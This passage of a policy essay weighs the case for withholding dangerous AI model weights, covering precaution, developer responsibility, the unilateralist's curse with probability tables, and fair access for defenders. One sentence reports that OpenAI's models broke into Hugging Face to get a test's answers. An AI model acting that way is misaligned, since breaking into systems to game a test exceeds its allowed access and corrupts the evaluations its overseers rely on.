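1. Some misuse, such as releasing an engineered virus, could cause enormous and permanent harm.
2. If a published model turns out to make this easier, nobody can recall it.
3. A developer that waits can still publish the model later.
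4. When the stakes are this high, it is worth paying something to keep both options open.
5. So a developer should hold back a possibly dangerous model until it has good evidence about the risk.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. It also acknowledges the benefits of open weights and recommends carefully weighing them against the risks before each release.

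Critics can attack the third premise, since waiting causes permanent losses too. A hospital that loses its records in an attack it could have prevented with the model doesn't get them back when the model is published. A company that dominates the market while others wait may stay dominant. But most of these losses are smaller than a pandemic, and governments have some means of correcting a monopoly. The objection therefore weakens the case for holding a model back indefinitely more than the case for holding it back while testing continues.

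Some people go further and appeal to precaution. They argue that because nobody can give credible probabilities for catastrophes that have never happened, a developer should avoid the option with the worst possible outcome. But publishing might lead to a pandemic, and restricting might help a government or company gain permanent control over everyone else, so a developer can't apply this rule without first deciding which outcome is worse.

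Precaution is more useful as a reason to test before publishing a model. In a few weeks, testers can learn a good deal about whether a model helps with dangerous biology, though its effect on the distribution of power is harder to measure. Just Security proposes that the US government test Chinese models and publish the results, then use that evidence to set standards and restrict models. It argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary, and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation.

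The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If that means waiting until somebody has been hurt, it is a poor rule for pandemics. But if a test before release can count as demonstrating harm, their position is close to Amodei's.

### Responsibility for what users do

A developer that publishes a dangerous model doesn't carry out the attacks that follow. The case for holding it partly responsible nevertheless has plausible premises:

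1. The developer can foresee that some people will use the model to cause serious harm.
2. The model will make a real difference to what they can do.
3. The developer could avoid contributing at a reasonable cost.
4. People who knowingly contribute to serious harm, without a good enough justification, share responsibility for it.

The usual reply is that the attacker is to blame, not the developer, because the attacker freely chose to do harm. By the same reasoning, people don't usually blame a shop for selling a knife that was later used in a murder.

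A developer can be to blame for an attack even when the attacker is fully to blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. A chemist who sells ingredients for nerve gas to anonymous buyers, for example, is culpable even though a murderer who uses them is fully guilty. The chemist differs from a knife seller in how much harm the product can do (H in the formula), how much it adds to what buyers could do anyway (u), and how easily the seller could have been more careful. A developer's responsibility likewise grows with u and H, and a model with a tiny u is like the knife.

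Developers of hosted models can use the same excuse when someone gets past their filters. It is more persuasive from a developer that made bypasses difficult and watched for misuse, because that developer took reasonable care. The excuse is fairer when used on behalf of ordinary users. If only a small minority misuse a model, the developer should try to stop them specifically before taking something useful away from everyone else. This counts in favour of vetting users and against heavy over-blocking.

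Sometimes no user intends harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to obtain the answers to a test, though nobody at OpenAI wanted a break-in. In such cases, only the people who built the models and set up the test could be responsible.

A harder disagreement is over whether failing to prevent harm is as bad as helping to cause it. Suppose publishing a model would enable ten attacks and prevent eleven. Someone who judges only by results would publish it, but someone who thinks helping an attacker is worse than leaving a defender without help might refuse. Both positions are coherent, and testing the model can't determine which is right.

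### One mistaken developer among many

Restricting a model is of limited use if another developer publishes a similar one. Even when every developer wants what is best for the world, the group tends to publish too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the reason. Each developer estimates the net benefit of publication. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but it takes only one developer to publish, so whether the model is published depends on the most optimistic estimate.

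Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model is in fact harmful, with a value of −1. Each developer's estimate is off by a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. A developer publishes by mistake if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. With N independent developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^N:

| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
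|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this example is greedy or careless. Commercial rewards for publishing would raise the figures.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could pool their evidence, accept a majority vote, or demand a stronger case before acting. If five developers with these errors voted, a majority would approve the harmful release only about 3% of the time.

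Developers who can't talk to one another can still raise their own standards for publishing. In one version of the model, each of four developers should publish only if it estimates the release's value at 1 or more, rather than at anything above zero. This would cut the chance of the harmful release from about 50% to 9%. A release with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because any one of the four can publish it.

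The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who were right to act alone, such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It argues that fear, loyalty and the difficulty of new ideas already hold people back, so a further rule favouring conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, which most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past only because other pressures against it were too strong.

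Those pressures seem weak in AI, where a company can gain users and prestige by publishing. The objection is still reasonable for models whose dangers are modest, because a mistake would do little harm and dissent is valuable. The essay itself concedes that weapons technology warrants particular caution.

Real developers' errors are also less independent than assumed in the table. Many developers use the same public tests, so they will often make the same mistake. If all their errors were identical, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16% however many developers there were, and a vote among them wouldn't lower it.

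The unilateralist's curse can also prevent good releases when too many people each hold a veto. If five regulators each had to approve a release worth +1, and their judgements were as uncertain as the developers', at least one would wrongly block it 58% of the time.

### "Someone else will release it anyway"

A developer that accepts all this may conclude that withholding its model is pointless. If somebody else is bound to publish a comparable model, the developer will only lose users by withholding its own. Closed developers use similar reasoning to justify building dangerous models, as Anthropic does in its policy.

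The value of restraint then depends on how long the delay is. Suppose the harmful events expected from model B, 20 if it is published and 0.2 if it is hosted, are totals for one year. If a rival will publish an equal model in six months, publishing model B now adds nearly 10 events. If the rival published last week, publishing model B adds almost none. AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months suggests that delays are short but long enough to matter. The rival's release is also uncertain, because China may yet tighten its rules.

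A delay also affects attackers and defenders differently. Commey models sophisticated attackers separately from ordinary defenders, who have fewer ways to obtain a comparable model. The attackers might steal one or get one some other way. With Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers take just over a year on average to get a substitute, and defenders take about 17 months. After one year of restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. If the model were published at the start, everyone would have access, so the share with access at one year would be 39 percentage points higher for attackers and 50 points higher for defenders.

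So far this favours publication. But amateurs who would never have found a substitute gain nearly 100 points, and whether publication is worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm they would do. That harm might be modest for hacking, where cheap tools already exist, but even a few amateurs with biological weapons could do enough to outweigh the benefits of publication.

The argument that "someone else will" publish has a moral weakness as well as a factual one. If five developers would each hold back provided the others did, but each expects the others to publish, all five will publish and each can say it predicted correctly. They could have avoided this by agreeing on a common rule, so it is fair to ask a developer that makes this argument what it has done to make publication by others less likely. Amodei at least proposes common testing that would include China, which he thinks is possible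 because biological weapons threaten China too.

### What restriction owes to the people it leaves out

Restricting release burdens people who have done nothing wrong, including defenders who are attacked while they wait for access. A developer or government that restricts release for everyone's safety owes those people an effort to reduce the burden and a fair procedure.

When a developer withholds a model's weights, researchers and customers can still get some of the benefits in other ways. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* treats publishing weights as one way to pursue the aims of openness and evaluates others. A developer that restricts its best model could publish smaller ones, give independent researchers deep access with the right to report what they find, and promise customers long notice before it withdraws a version. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes replacing the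 choice between open and closed with tiers of openness based on the setting and how much safety a developer has demonstrated. Unlike published weights, most of these substitutes depend on the developer continuing to keep its promises.

Fair criteria for access should depend on what applicants need and how well they can protect the model. Large companies meet such tests easily, so a developer that picks only well-known partners will tend to leave out the volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or the clinic with one technician. The developer could give them help instead of access, for example by having a trusted organisation check and repair their software.

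Rejected applicants should also be told why and be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. Publishing the criteria may help a few impostors prepare, but the developer can still keep secret how it checks identity. The White House has not published its rules for choosing trusted partners, so an excluded company has nothing to contest.

Outside oversight is especially important when the same company decides who gets access and profits from the decision. If the government decides instead, it needs oversight too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any American system for licensing weights should include the Constitution's protections for speech, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Those protections have traditionally included clear standards, prompt decisions and court review. Bostrom and colleagues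 suggest that there may be moral grounds for letting everyone affected by a shared risk vote on it, as well as those able to act.

A restriction that gives defenders a head start should have an end date, because each extra month of waiting adds less protection. Commey derives the chance that selected defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers get a substitute or the developer publishes the model. In an illustrative case where defenders need about five months on average, that chance is 60% after six months of early access, 70% after a year and 72% after two. The second year adds two percentage points but makes everyone else wait another twelve months. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, no head start would succeed more than about 11% of the time.

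A fixed release date can be too early or too late, so Commey would tie early access to milestones such as tested repairs and protected systems. The release of new foreign model weights or a sharp fall in running costs should also trigger a review. For a model that could help make a pandemic virus, there may be no safe release date. In that case, the developer should regularly give the public a fresh justification for keeping the model restricted.

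### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the July dispute was about facts that researchers could measure but mostly haven't.

| Factual question | What is known |
|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Tests before release give a good idea, but later retraining may increase it |
| How soon will a comparable open model appear? | Within about four to seven months for hacking; no similar estimate for biology |
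| Do attackers or defenders gain more? | Little direct evidence; the answer probably differs between hacking and biology |
| How often do filters block real defensive work? | One well-documented case at Hugging Face, and no rate |

Which release policy does best depends on the assumptions. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, continued restriction in 18%, and publishing with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. Narrowing the range of assumptions lowered the share for continued restriction to 8%, and widening it raised the share to 32%.

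People could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose publishing a model would certainly save 500 lives through better research, but would add a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people. The expected number of deaths from the pandemic is 100, so a person who counts every expected life equally would publish. Another might refuse because a catastrophe on that scale could also destroy institutions and prevent future generations from being born, or because nobody has the right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. The first person could reply that the 500 people who would die without the research never agreed to that either.

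They might also disagree about whom to trust. People who fear governments and large companies more than criminals will accept more misuse in return for models that nobody can withdraw, while those who fear criminals more will accept more central control.
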